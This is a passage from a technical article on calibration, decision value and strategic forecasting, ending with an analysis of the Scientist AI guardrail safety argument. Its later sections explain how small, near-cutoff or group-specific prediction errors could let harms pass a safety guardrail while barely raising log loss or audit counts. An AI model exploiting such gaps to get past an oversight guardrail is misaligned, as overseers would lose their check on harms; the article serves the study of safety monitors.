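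Collins and Altman concluded that the Framingham equation had no clinical benefit at the 20% cutoff for either sex, making it about as useful as no model. Using QRISK2, a forerunner of the QRISK3 calculator, identified five more cases per 1,000 men than the Framingham equation at the same cutoff, with no more needless treatment. For women, it identified two more per 1,000 than either the Framingham equation or no model. Cholesterol readings were missing for 78% of the patients, so these figures depend heavily on values the researchers estimated statistically.

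Much of the loss for men came from the Framingham equation overstating their risk. With a 20% cutoff, it picked out about as many men, and about as many who later fell ill, as QRISK2 did with a 15% cutoff. A doctor who knew about the overstatement could have subtracted five percentage points from each man's predicted risk and recovered most of the difference. No single correction would have worked for women, because the error changed with age.

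Comparing two models only with each other can miss this kind of harm. In the data used in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration lowered the models' net benefit but hardly affected the differences between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways. The better model can still be worse than using no model, so the comparison has to include the two defaults.

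### Whether to test a model further

A test on past cases gives only an estimate of a model's value. Vickers and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, argue that the appropriate ways to account for this sampling error are the value of information and the probability of benefit, rather than the usual test of whether the estimate differs significantly from zero.

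Suppose a trial estimates the guardrail's value at 0.05 units per request, with a standard error of 0.05. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 16% chance that the guardrail is worse than having no guardrail. The benefit is not statistically significant. But an operator who waits for significance gives up an expected 50,000 units over the next million requests, so if she has to decide now, she should use the guardrail.

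She might instead run a larger trial. If a perfect trial would show the guardrail's exact value, she could drop the guardrail if that value was negative, and her expected gain would rise from 0.05 to about 0.054 units a request. A perfect trial is worth about 4,200 units over a million requests, and a real one is worth less. If the estimate were 0.40 with the same standard error, further testing would be worth almost nothing, provided future requests resemble those in the trial.

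## Calibration that protects decisions

A trial can show what a predictor is worth to one operator who knows her costs. A developer who supplies the same predictor to many users rarely knows their costs, and usually tests the predictor's calibration instead. If the calibration were perfect, every user could safely apply her own break-even cutoff to the predictions. Real predictors are only nearly calibrated, and some kinds of near-calibration give users no protection against bad decisions.

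Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) give an extreme example in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. On half of all days the forecast chance of rain is 50.01%, and it stays dry. On the other half the forecast is 49.99%, and it rains. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast exceeds 50% is wrong every day. She would be right half the time without a forecast, and every day if she knew that 50.01% meant a dry day and 49.99% meant rain.

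The reference probability p in this section is the true frequency of the event among cases with the same prediction. In the example, p is 0 when q is 50.01% and 1 when q is 49.99%.

### Four measures of miscalibration

The *expected calibration error*, the average gap between q and p, is 50.01 percentage points for these forecasts.

The *smooth calibration error* multiplies each difference q − p by a weight between −1 and 1, then averages the results. The weights are chosen to make this average as large as possible, but the weights for two predictions can't differ by more than the predictions themselves do. Without that limit, the largest average would come from a weight of +1 for every prediction that is too high and −1 for every one that is too low, which gives the expected calibration error. With the limit, the weights for 49.99% and 50.01% can differ by at most 0.0002, so the two large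 errors nearly cancel and the smooth error is only 0.005 percentage points.

The *distance to calibration* is the average amount by which the predictions would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. For the umbrella forecasts it is 0.01 percentage points. The nearest calibrated predictor may use information that the original predictions leave out, which can make the distance surprisingly short. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example. With one choice of numbers, the forecast is 37.5% on half of all days and 62.5% on the other half, and it rains on half the days in each group. Relabelling both forecasts as 50% changes each by 12.5 percentage points. But if a fifth of the days in the first group were certain to be wet and a fifth of those in the second were certain to be dry, changing only those days' forecasts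 to 50% would also produce perfect calibration, with an average change of 2.5 points. Records of forecasts and outcomes cannot show whether such days exist. The smooth error can be computed from those records alone, and it is always within a factor of two of the shortest distance consistent with them.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, start from the user's losses instead. They calculate how much a user's average payoff would rise if she replaced each q with p. For the guardrail, this is how much more value the operator would get if she knew the distortion than if she trusted the predictor. The *calibration decision loss* is the largest such rise over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the payoff is 1 for being right about the umbrella and 0 for being wrong, knowing what the forecasts mean would raise the user's payoff from 0 to 1, so the calibration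 decision loss is 1, the highest possible value.

| Measure | Umbrella forecasts | Changes continuously with the predictions | Limits the loss of every user who trusts the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.5001 | No | Yes, to twice its value |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.00005 | Yes | No |
| Distance to calibration | 0.0001 | Yes | No |
| Calibration decision loss | 1 | No | Yes, by definition |

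There is a good case for a calibration measure that changes only slightly when predictions change slightly. Gopalan and Hu ask whether a developer who finds a large expected calibration error has a miscalibrated model, or whether a minute change to its predictions would remove the error. Sorting predictions into bins, a common way to estimate the error, doesn't settle this, because the result can depend on the number of bins. Suppose a model predicts 49.99% and 50.01% equally often, and the event always happens after the first forecast and never after the second. With ten equal bins, the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and comparing each bin's average forecast with its outcomes gives an error of 50.01 points. With eleven, they share the middle bin and the error is zero. But a user with a cutoff changes her action abruptly when a prediction crosses it, so any measure that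 puts a limit on her loss must also be able to jump.

Both measures that limit the loss are also hard to estimate, because they depend on p at every prediction value, and many values may have few cases. A newer measure, cutoff calibration error, needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee, because it compares the user only with rules that follow the order of the predictions. Gopalan and Hu would like a measure that protects decisions, is easy to estimate, ignores tiny changes and extends beyond two outcomes, but they know of none.

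### Why expected calibration error can overstate the loss

A large expected calibration error may not change a particular user's decisions. Hu and Wu describe forecasts of a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is 20 points, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% makes the same decisions as she would with accurate forecasts. A user with a cutoff of 30% takes an umbrella on the 40% days, which she wouldn't do if the forecast were an accurate 20%.

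The expected calibration error can also be much larger than any user's average loss. If predictions are spread evenly from 1% to 100% and each is one percentage point too high, the expected calibration error is 1 point. For any one cutoff, this changes only about 1% of decisions, and each of those loses little because the case is close to break-even. No user with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses more than about 0.0001 on average, a hundredth of the expected calibration error. Regret was proportional to d² for the same two reasons when no error exceeded d and cases were spread smoothly.

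If the predictions are bunched together, the saving disappears. A forecaster who always reports 50% when the true frequency is 51% also has an expected calibration error of 1 point. Someone with a cutoff just above 50% never takes an umbrella and is right 49% of the time, when always taking one would make her right 51% of the time. She loses 2 points. In general,

**(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × expected calibration error,**

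and these two examples come close to the two ends of the range.

The worst-off user may have any number of actions, but a developer can estimate her loss to within a factor of two by checking only tasks with two actions and a single cutoff. Hu and Wu use the fact that any task with bounded payoffs behaves, as log loss does, like a weighted combination of these simpler tasks. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest loss at any single cutoff is therefore at least half the calibration decision loss.

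The scale from 0 to 1 works better for the umbrella decision than for the guardrail. On this scale, allowing a harm is a loss of 1, and wrongly blocking a harmless request is a loss of about 0.01. With a calibration decision loss of only 0.01, the guardrail's operator could therefore lose as much as 0.99 units a request, about the same as by blocking everything. For rare and severe harms, the loss at the user's own cutoff is much more informative than a limit that covers every possible user.

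The two measures also differ in how small a forecaster can make them against an adversary. In *online calibration*, a forecaster predicts T outcomes one after another, while an adversary who knows the method and the history chooses the outcomes. Any method without randomness fails, because the adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. With random forecasts, the best known methods reduce the expected calibration error slightly faster than T^(−1/3), and no method can do better than about T^(−0.456). Hu and Wu give an algorithm that achieves a calibration decision loss of order log T / √T, which is optimal apart from the logarithm. It rounds its forecasts to a grid of values and controls the bias at each one. Many of these biases add to the expected calibration error, but only those near a user's cutoff can hurt that user.

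### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues introduced a weaker requirement in 2023. As Hu and Wu explain it, the *U-calibration error* compares a user who trusts the forecasts with one who ignores them and always takes the best fixed action. The error is the most by which the trusting user does worse, over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the error is zero, trusting the forecasts is never worse than having no forecast, so the predictor isn't clinically harmful at any cutoff. The error for the umbrella forecasts is about 0.5, because a user with a cutoff of 50% is always wrong when she trusts the forecasts and would be right half the time if she ignored them.

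Here too, it is enough to check users with two actions and one cutoff. If none of them would do better by ignoring the forecasts, the U-calibration error is zero.

Hu and Wu show how much U-calibration can miss with the example of a forecaster who reports 25% on every dry day and 75% on every wet day, where the two kinds of day are equally common. Users with cutoffs between 25% and 75% are right every day. Those with lower cutoffs always take an umbrella and those with higher cutoffs never do, just as they would without a forecast. The U-calibration error is therefore zero. But a user with a cutoff of 20% carries an umbrella on every dry day, even though a forecast of 25% means that it certainly won't rain.

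### Adding noise to the predictions

A developer may have a predictor that is a small distance η from calibration but no outcome data to correct it with. Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to each prediction gives users some protection. With noise of size about √η, a user who trusts the noisy predictions loses at most order √η in average payoff compared with using any perfectly calibrated predictor within distance η of the original. This holds for every task with payoffs between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error is also at most of order √η.

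The proof balances two costs. Noise of average size w would cost a user up to 2w even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. In return, it hides the difference between the original prediction and the nearby calibrated one. After the noise, both lead to almost the same distribution of predictions, and so to almost the same decisions. What remains of the difference shrinks as w grows, in proportion to η/w. For noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve common in work on data privacy, the total is at most

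2w + 8η/w,

which is smallest when w = 2√η, and then equals 8√η.

For the umbrella forecasts, η is 0.0001 and the best w is two percentage points. This much noise moves a forecast of 50.01% below 50% almost half the time, so the user is right on 49.8% of days instead of none. She does nearly as well as she would with a constant forecast of 50%, but she could be right every day if she knew what the forecasts meant.

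No better rate is possible without seeing outcomes. Hartline and colleagues construct a predictor at distance η from calibration whose nearby calibrated predictor contains information that the original lacks. However one processes the original predictions, some user loses at least √η/2 compared with using the calibrated ones. This result doesn't apply to a developer who has outcomes and can use them to relabel the predictions. But forecasters who care about decisions shouldn't aim for a short distance to calibration and add noise afterwards. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that approach can't guarantee a loss below about 1% over a million online forecasts, while Hu and Wu's direct method guarantees about 0.1%.

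Adding noise works poorly for the guardrail because two percentage points of noise is more than the 1% cutoff. With an undistorted forecast for the two groups of requests, which have a 0.1% and a 5% chance of harm, the noise would make the guardrail block about 61% of the safer group. The expected loss would rise from 0.184 to about 0.69 units a request, which is higher than the 0.584 expected from allowing everything. The theorem's limit of 8√η, or 0.08, amounts to nearly 8 units a request on the guardrail's scale.

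Many predictors may not need the noise. If the bias changes only gradually with the prediction, the expected calibration error is already of order √η. The umbrella forecasts don't meet this condition, because they go from about 50 points too low to 50 points too high as the prediction changes by 0.02 points. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a jump, but users could produce one by disguising their requests to get just under a known cutoff. A low smooth error also gives some protection to people who respond to predictions gradually instead of switching at a cutoff.

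### Decision calibration

A developer who does know the outcomes could in principle correct each distinct prediction separately, but this takes too much data when there are many possible outcomes. For example, a program that classifies skin lesions into seven types reports seven probabilities, and hardly any two patients receive the same seven. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes correcting only the errors that could affect someone's decision.

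*Decision calibration* is defined for a set of users, each with her own losses and the decision rule that would be best for her if the predictions were right. Any user can treat the predictions as true probabilities and calculate the average loss that a rule should produce. A predictor has decision calibration for the set if this calculated loss equals the actual average loss for every pairing of a user's losses with a user's rule, whether or not both belong to the same user.

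Each user then knows in advance the average loss from her own decisions, and she can't reduce it by switching to another user's rule. Her own rule has the lowest loss calculated from the predictions, and the calculated losses are all correct, so it also has the lowest actual loss.

If the set includes every possible loss function for a given number of actions, decision calibration has a simpler form. In each group of cases to which a user's rule assigns the same action, the average prediction must equal the average outcome. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a correction algorithm for users with K actions:

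1. Among all the ways such a user might divide the predictions between her actions, find the one with the largest total bias.
2. In each of its K groups, subtract the average prediction from the average outcome.
3. Add this difference to every prediction in the group, keeping all probabilities between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no division has a total bias above a chosen tolerance τ.

Each round reduces the mean squared error, so the process stops after at most on the order of K/τ² rounds. The data required grow polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, whereas with full calibration the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. The search in step 1 is hard to compute exactly, so in practice the algorithm replaces the sharp division with a gradual one.

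We can illustrate the corrections with the guardrail, applying them only at its cutoff of 1%. The earlier predictor reports 1.1% instead of 0.1% for the safer 90% of requests and correctly reports 5% for the rest, so the guardrail blocks everything. The average prediction is 1.49%, but only 0.59% of requests would cause harm. An operator relying on the predictions would expect allowing everything to cause an average loss of 1.475 units per request, but the actual average would be 0.584.

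The first round subtracts 0.9 points from every prediction, giving 0.2% and 4.1%. The guardrail now allows the safer group and blocks the other, which are already the right decisions. The second round subtracts 0.1 points from the allowed group's predictions and adds 0.9 points to the blocked group's, giving the true frequencies of 0.1% and 5%. As before, the operator can learn the blocked group's true frequency only by releasing or investigating some of its requests.

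Correcting at one cutoff can miss mistakes. Half of the blocked requests might have a prediction of 2% and a true frequency of 0.5%, while the other half have a prediction of 8% and a true frequency of 9.5%. The average prediction and the average true frequency are both 5%, so the blocked group passes the test, although the guardrail should allow the first half. A test at a 5% cutoff would reveal the problem. With only two outcomes, predictions that are unbiased on both sides of every cutoff are perfectly calibrated, so the saving in data comes mainly in problems with many outcomes.

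Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public collection of skin-lesion images, using a neural network with an accuracy of about 90%. In one illustration, a hospital had to decide whether to treat each patient. Before the correction, the hospital's actual losses were generally much larger than those calculated from the predictions, and afterwards the two almost matched. The main test used three actions and 500 loss functions with randomly chosen values. The gap between calculated and actual losses narrowed within about five rounds, both on average and for the worst of the 500. The decisions improved only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points, and the squared error fell by 0.010.

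They also tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, using 40,000 images for the correction and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 categories, the algorithm still narrowed the gap, but by less, and it needed more rounds and overfit more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average. An older method called Dirichlet calibration worked with ten categories but did very badly with 1,000. These results give much more support to the guarantee about knowing one's losses than to any claim that decisions improve greatly. Random loss functions also represent real users poorly, because real users' losses are often as lopsided as the guardrail's.

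### Small groups and multicalibration

All the guarantees so far are averages over cases, and they compare the user only with rules that depend on the prediction. Even a predictor that reports the overall frequency for everyone gets a perfect score of zero on all these measures, though it is useless for telling cases apart. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can rely on its average loss across patients but can't promise any one patient a low expected loss.

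An average can hide cases where the decision leads to large losses. Suppose a million requests all receive a prediction of 0.5%, and 0.5% of them would cause harm. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, and the guardrail allows every request. But 10,000 of the requests come through a new plug-in and have a 5% chance of harm, while the rest have a chance of about 0.45%. Allowing the plug-in's requests leads to an average loss 4 units higher per request than blocking them, or 40,000 units in total. The calibration decision loss is still zero, because nobody could avoid this extra loss by reinterpreting a prediction that is the same for every request.

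*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires calibration overall and within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. If the collection includes the plug-in's requests, the predictor can no longer report 0.5% for all of them, since 5% of them would cause harm. Gopalan and Hu add that multicalibration can rule out uninformative predictors. With a rich enough collection of groups, a multicalibrated predictor does about as well as the best rule in a comparison class, for many loss functions at once.

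How much multicalibration helps depends on who chooses the groups and how much data and computing power they have. A new plug-in may have too few recorded outcomes to test, and a group that nobody listed gets no guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't extend to individual requests, because requests within a listed group can still differ in ways the predictor misses. An operator who knows that her forecasts are calibrated only for certain groups may therefore prefer a more cautious rule than her break-even cutoff.

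## How far a biased predictor can steer outcomes

Suppose the guardrail's predictor slightly understates the danger of 100 requests, each with just over a 1% chance of causing harm, so the guardrail allows them all. On average, one of them causes harm, and the operator loses 99 units. She also avoids losing 99 units from wrongly blocking the other 99. Her regret is close to zero, but with accurate predictions the guardrail would have blocked all 100 requests, which would have prevented someone from being harmed and denied 99 people what they asked for.

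As the probability nears the cutoff, the operator's two expected losses become almost equal and the regret from a flip approaches zero, but the flip's effect on other people hardly changes. A supplier who earns a fee for every allowed request gains as much from a flip at 1.01% as from one at 5%. A distortion can therefore add very little to the operator's expected loss and still shift a lot of harm or profit between other people. How much it can shift depends on how accurate the predictor has to be.

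### The reach of a small log loss

Suppose the predictor's excess log loss can't be more than ε. In the guardrail examples, p is again the ideal posterior.

On a single query, the cheapest way to flip the decision is to report a probability just on the other side of the cutoff t. For small distances, the excess log loss of doing so is about (p − t)² / (2t(1 − t)). Setting this equal to ε gives the greatest distance from which a report can cross the cutoff:

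**reach ≈ √(2t(1 − t)ε).**

With a cutoff of 1% and ε = 10⁻⁶ nats, the reach is 0.014 percentage points. If the predictor understated the risk of every request by this much, about 700 decisions in a million would flip. These flips would add about 7 harms and only 5 units of regret.

A limit on the average excess is much weaker because, as with root-mean-square error, the distortion can all fall on the requests nearest the cutoff. Suppose the density of requests near the cutoff is ρ, and the predictor flips everything within a distance s above it while reporting every other probability exactly. The average excess is then

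ρ × ∫ u² / (2t(1 − t)) du, for u from 0 to s, which equals ρs³ / (6t(1 − t)).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for the share flipped, ρ × s, gives

**largest share flipped one way ≈ (6t(1 − t)ερ²)^(1/3).**

With ρ = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is (6 × 0.0099 × 10⁻⁶ × 25)^(1/3) = 0.0114, or about 11,400 requests in a million. (The exact log-loss formula gives about 11,600.) These are the requests whose chance of harm is between 1% and 1.23%. Their average chance of harm is 1.11%, so allowing them adds about 127 harms.

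Those harms add about 12,600 units to the operator's loss, but she also avoids about 11,300 wrongful blocks, so her regret is only about 1,300 units. The table shows how these figures change as the predictor improves.

| Average excess log loss (nats) | Flips per million | Extra harms | Operator's regret (units) | Share of the harms' cost offset by fewer wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 11,400 | 127 | 1,300 | 90% |
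| 10⁻⁹ | 1,140 | 11.5 | 13 | 99% |
| 10⁻¹² | 114 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 99.9% |

Making the excess a thousand times smaller reduces regret by a factor of 100 but the number of flipped decisions by a factor of only 10. An operator who tracks her own regret would therefore stop noticing the distortion long before it became negligible for the people harmed.

Counting harms wouldn't quickly reveal the bias. If the predictor reported just under 1% for each of the 11,400 requests, an auditor would expect about 114 harms among them and find about 127. Even if the predictions were accurate, chance would produce an excess at least that large about one time in nine. The auditor would also have to know which requests to check.

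These figures are a worst case. To reach them, a predictor would need an accurate p for every request and errors of exactly the right size, all in one direction and all just above the cutoff. The formula gives no reason to expect this from a real predictor. Errors in both directions could flip about 18,100 decisions, but their effects would mostly cancel, leaving about 16 extra harms. Replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual change in action would lower the bound.

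### Forecasters who profit from the decision

*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a forecaster with a reason to distort its predictions. A shopping platform forecasts how likely each of its products is to be good, and customers see the forecast but not the algorithm behind it. The platform gains 1 for each sale and loses λ times its miscalibration. The loss represents damage to its reputation. Miscalibration is the average distance between the claimed probability that a product is good and p, the true frequency of good products among those with the same claim.

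In one example, three-eighths of products are worth +1 to the customer, half are worth −1 and an eighth are worth −2. A customer who knew nothing else would lose 0.375 on average by buying, so they wouldn't buy. If the platform selling the products faced no penalty for miscalibration, it would praise all of them, so customers would ignore it and it would sell nothing.

If λ is at least 2, the platform can sell three-quarters of its products, twice as many as if it had revealed the quality of each one, with forecasts that are perfectly calibrated. It puts all the good products in a group with an equal number of the −1 products, and says truthfully that each product in the group has an even chance of being good. Customers are willing to buy these products but only break even on them, so the forecasts are worth nothing to them.

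When λ is smaller, customers have to be warier, because the platform would gain by recommending too many products. At λ = 1, the platform recommends five-eighths of its products and customers buy a recommended product four-fifths of the time, so it sells half of its products. Its payoff is λ/2 for λ up to 5/4 and keeps rising until λ reaches 2. A heavier penalty for miscalibration therefore helps the platform by making its claims believable. These results assume a measure of distance under which the penalty for even a tiny exaggeration is proportional to its size.

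Log loss doesn't have that property, and Guo and Shmaya show what changes without it. In their example, a quarter of products are worth +1 to customers and the rest −1, so customers break even when a product has a 50% chance of being good. If customers bought whenever the platform claimed 50%, the platform would add a few more bad products to the group, because a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty. Customers therefore require a higher claim before they buy. For a group in which half the products are good, the platform claims 82% when λ = 1 and 55% when λ = 10. Customers know that only half are good and still buy. After subtracting the miscalibration penalty, the platform's payoff is 0.37 when λ = 1 and 0.48 when λ = 10. It approaches 0.5 as λ grows, whereas full disclosure would earn 0.25.

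Guo and Shmaya also checked forecasts from the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and 53.1% received an accepted offer within two weeks. The gap is far too large to be chance and is in the direction their model predicts. But an ordinary modelling error could produce the same gap, and the sample covers one county for two weeks, so this is weak evidence that Redfin exaggerated on purpose.

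### Users who take forecasts at face value

Customers in that model work out what an inflated claim really means. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) instead assume that the user trusts the forecast completely and that only a limit on the expected calibration error restrains the forecaster. They ask which predictor is best for the forecaster within that limit.

When a quarter of the products are good, a perfectly calibrated forecaster can report 50% for half of all products, as long as that half includes all the good ones. If the limit on the expected calibration error is one percentage point, the group can grow to 52% of products. Each further point of permitted error raises the share of products sold by another two percentage points. Most of the forecaster's influence therefore comes from choosing which products to group together, which calibration allows.

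Feng and Tang prove that when the forecaster's payoff depends only on the user's action, the best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in the middle. They note that neural networks often make similar errors at high and low probabilities, and suggest that the result may explain this if the training loss is treated as the forecaster's payoff. The analogy is loose, since a network can become overconfident without anyone benefiting from its users' decisions.

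Decision calibration doesn't remove this power either. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang and Fang (2025) give an algorithm that uses past data to look for the decision-calibrated predictor most favourable to the sender. With a single receiver, the sender does as well as if she had known the true prior distribution.

In the guardrail example with two groups of requests, a supplier who wanted everything allowed could report the overall frequency of harm, 0.59%, for every request. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, and therefore decision-calibrated. Compared with an undistorted forecast, it raises allowed harms from 900 to 5,900 per million requests and increases the operator's loss by 0.40 units per request. The operator could detect the distortion using log loss if she had a better predictor for comparison, because the distorted forecast's average excess log loss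 is about 0.009 nats, some 9,000 times the limit in the worst case above.

A forecaster can also exploit a receiver who learns from experience. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers a receiver who judges each forecast by how often the event has followed it so far. In the paper's example, calibrated forecasts can earn the forecaster at most 2 per period. Suppose she instead says "low" when the probability is 20% and "high" when it is 80% for the first half of the game, which earns her 2 per period under the paper's payoff table. Then she swaps the two labels. The receiver's averages change slowly, so he soon takes "low" to mean a probability between 25% and 50%, when it is really 80%. He then picks an action that suits her, and she earns about 3.09 per period in this half. Over the whole game she averages about 2.55, or 27% more than a calibrated forecaster could. A receiver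 who gave more weight to recent outcomes would be harder to exploit in this way.

### The argument that coordinated errors are unlikely

A platform or a supplier profits from steering its users, but a predictor that nobody rewards for its effects has no such incentive. Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument for Scientist AI on this difference. They designate a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and ask whether training could produce a predictor whose errors let that harm past the guardrail. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its guarded answers, rather than withholding every answer, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than the threshold A_safe. The argument has three premises.

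**Serious harm needs coordinated underestimates.** The argument covers harms that require many false "safe" judgments, or a few very far from the truth. One example is a chatbot that gradually damages its users' mental health. The guardrail would have to misjudge many turns in each conversation, with many users, and the mistakes would have to fit together.

Such patterns are rare among possible predictors. Bengio and colleagues compare predictors with about the same training loss, which are about equally far from the ideal posterior. They write R for the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any such group before training. In the chatbot example, suppose the harm needs 100 mistaken judgments for each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). They give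 this number only to show the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. A predictor answers an enormous number of queries, and only a few matter for a particular harm. If its errors pointed in a random direction, those few queries would almost always account for about the same share of the total squared error as they do of all queries. The chance of a much larger share falls exponentially with the number of queries.

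**Training does not favour dangerous predictors.** It never rewards a prediction for its consequences, so it could favour them only by accident, if they shared some feature that the optimiser responds to. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the fraction of dangerous predictors among those with similar loss.

The theorem then states that, at every step of training,

**chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.**

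Training can raise the dangerous fraction at each level of loss to at most C × R, so the average over all levels can't exceed C × R either. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if C × R is small, and nobody has measured C or R. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, which could show that R is large but could never prove that it is small.

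The argument also requires that the ideal posterior itself would keep the whole deployment within A_safe, a condition the theorem doesn't cover.

LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, is more confident in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), than in the paper. The announcement says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under the stated conditions, and that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper acknowledges that it has not formally established a small R for any specific harm.

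### Harms that need one flip

Some harms take only one wrong approval, such as approving a command that cuts the power to a hospital. As with any single decision changed by a prediction error, the added risk is large only if the predictor badly understates the danger.

Low average log loss doesn't rule out a large error on a single request. An average excess of 10⁻⁶ nats over a million requests adds up to 1 nat. If all of that falls on one request, it is enough for the predictor to report a 36% chance of harm as just under 1%. The rarity argument is also much weaker here, because there is no long list of unlikely mistakes whose probabilities multiply together. If one predictor in a hundred makes the fatal mistake, R is at least 1%.

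Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their argument, and LawZero likewise says the case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. Such mistakes may well be the main danger for harms that need only one approval, and an operator would need some other protection against them.

### Harms that need thousands

The argument is much stronger when the harm requires thousands of separate errors. In the worst case for the guardrail, 11,400 errors are all in the same direction. If each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the rest, the chance of this would be about 10^(−3,400), even without requiring the errors to be the right sizes.

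However, errors often share a cause. A predictor that set the odds of harm about 19% too low on every request would flip the same 11,400 decisions through a single mistake. An error that broad would probably show up in the log loss, because even on a request with a 0.5% chance of harm, it would add about 0.0001 nats, a hundred times the average allowed in the worst case.

A narrower mistake can get past both protections. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come through one plug-in and have a 1.2% chance of harm, but the predictor fails to connect two facts in its data and reports 0.99% for all of them. Because the requests are alike, this one error flips all 10,000 decisions without any coordination, adding about 120 harms. The average excess log loss over the million requests is about 0.000002 nats.

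The geometric argument depends on the number of *independent* errors that a harm requires, and here that number may be one. Bengio and colleagues also warn that their estimate of rarity can fail if the dangerous errors barely affect the training loss. Small errors near a cutoff barely affect it. They argue that training penalises systematic misunderstandings because these usually conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and other related statements. This is plausible for a misunderstanding that affects many subjects, but less so for one about a single plug-in that few other statements mention.

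A test of calibration within listed groups could find the mistake if the plug-in's requests were one of those groups. The predictor's probabilities imply 99 harms among the 10,000 requests, but about 120 would occur, roughly two standard deviations more.

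## Errors in very small probabilities of catastrophe

An auditor can compare 99 expected harms with 120 actual ones because requests with a 1% risk produce enough harms to count. If each of the 10,000 requests had a one-in-a-million risk, they would most likely produce no harm, and the auditor couldn't tell an accurate predictor from one that was wrong by a factor of ten.

Very small risks matter when the harm is large enough. Suppose wrongly blocking a request is still a loss of 1 unit for the guardrail's operator, but allowing a harmful request is now a catastrophe, with a loss of 999,999 units. The break-even cutoff is then one in a million. For most of this section, p is the true frequency of the event. Where nobody could observe a frequency, as with an experiment that might destroy the Earth, p is a posterior probability.

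### Additive and relative error

The additive error in a prediction is the difference between q and p, and the relative error depends on their ratio. Reporting 1.1% for a 1% risk is an additive error of 0.001 and a relative error of 10%. Reporting 0.1001% for a risk of one in a million is also an additive error of 0.001, but it overstates the risk about a thousandfold.

A guarantee that the additive error never exceeds 0.001 is useful to an operator with a 1% cutoff, because it limits her regret to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 unit a request. With a cutoff of one in a million, she can't use the same guarantee to tell which side of the cutoff a small risk is on. A predictor that outputs zero for every risk up to 0.1% satisfies the guarantee. The guardrail would then allow a request whose risk is a thousand times the cutoff, with an expected loss of about 1,000 units, compared with a loss of 1 unit from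 blocking it. To block everything that might be over the cutoff, she would have to block every request, since even a prediction of zero could mean a risk of 0.1%.

Bengio and colleagues assume that, as computing power grows, the additive error in Scientist AI's predicted probability q, measured against the ideal posterior, falls below a shrinking limit δ on nearly all queries. They propose making threshold decisions with a margin based on δ. For a cutoff of one in a million, this works only once δ is well below one in a million, and the assumption includes no estimate of how much computing power that would take.

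### Errors in log-odds

The guardrail in that design applies its cutoff to log-odds, which suit small probabilities better. A tiny probability nearly equals its odds, so a fixed error in log-odds multiplies the probability by a nearly fixed factor.

| Error in log-odds | 50% becomes | 1% becomes | One in a million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 52.5% | 1.10% | 1.1 in a million |
| +0.69 | 66.7% | 1.98% | 2 in a million |
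| +2.3 | 90.9% | 9.2% | 10 in a million |

A limit of 0.1 on the log-odds error would keep a one-in-a-million estimate within about 10% of the truth. This limit is much harder to meet than a limit of 0.001 on the error in the probability itself, which would allow the estimate for a one-in-a-million risk to be anything up to about one in a thousand (a log-odds of about −6.9).

The guardrail subtracts one log-odds estimate from another, so errors that shift both estimates equally cancel out. If the predictor reports a tenth of the true risk both with and without the answer, the difference is still right. An error in only one estimate stays in the difference. Suppose releasing an answer raises the risk from one in a million to ten in a million, an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. A predictor that reports one in a million in both cases has an additive error of only 0.000009, but the guardrail calculates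 an increase of zero.

A probability of zero has infinitely negative log-odds, so Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a small floor to that floor before taking the logarithm. But with a floor of one in 10,000, the guardrail would again detect no increase in the example, even with perfect predictions.

### The cost of hiding most of a risk

Suppose a predictor understates a small risk by a factor of k, reporting p/k. Its expected excess log loss is

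p ln k + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p/k)).

When x is small, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so the second term is about −p + p/k. The total is

**excess log loss ≈ p(ln k − 1 + 1/k).**

If a predictor understates a small probability p by a factor of k = 10, its expected log loss on that query rises by about 1.4p nats. Reporting a one-in-a-million risk as one in ten million therefore adds only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats, about as much as reporting 49.92% for a probability of 50%.

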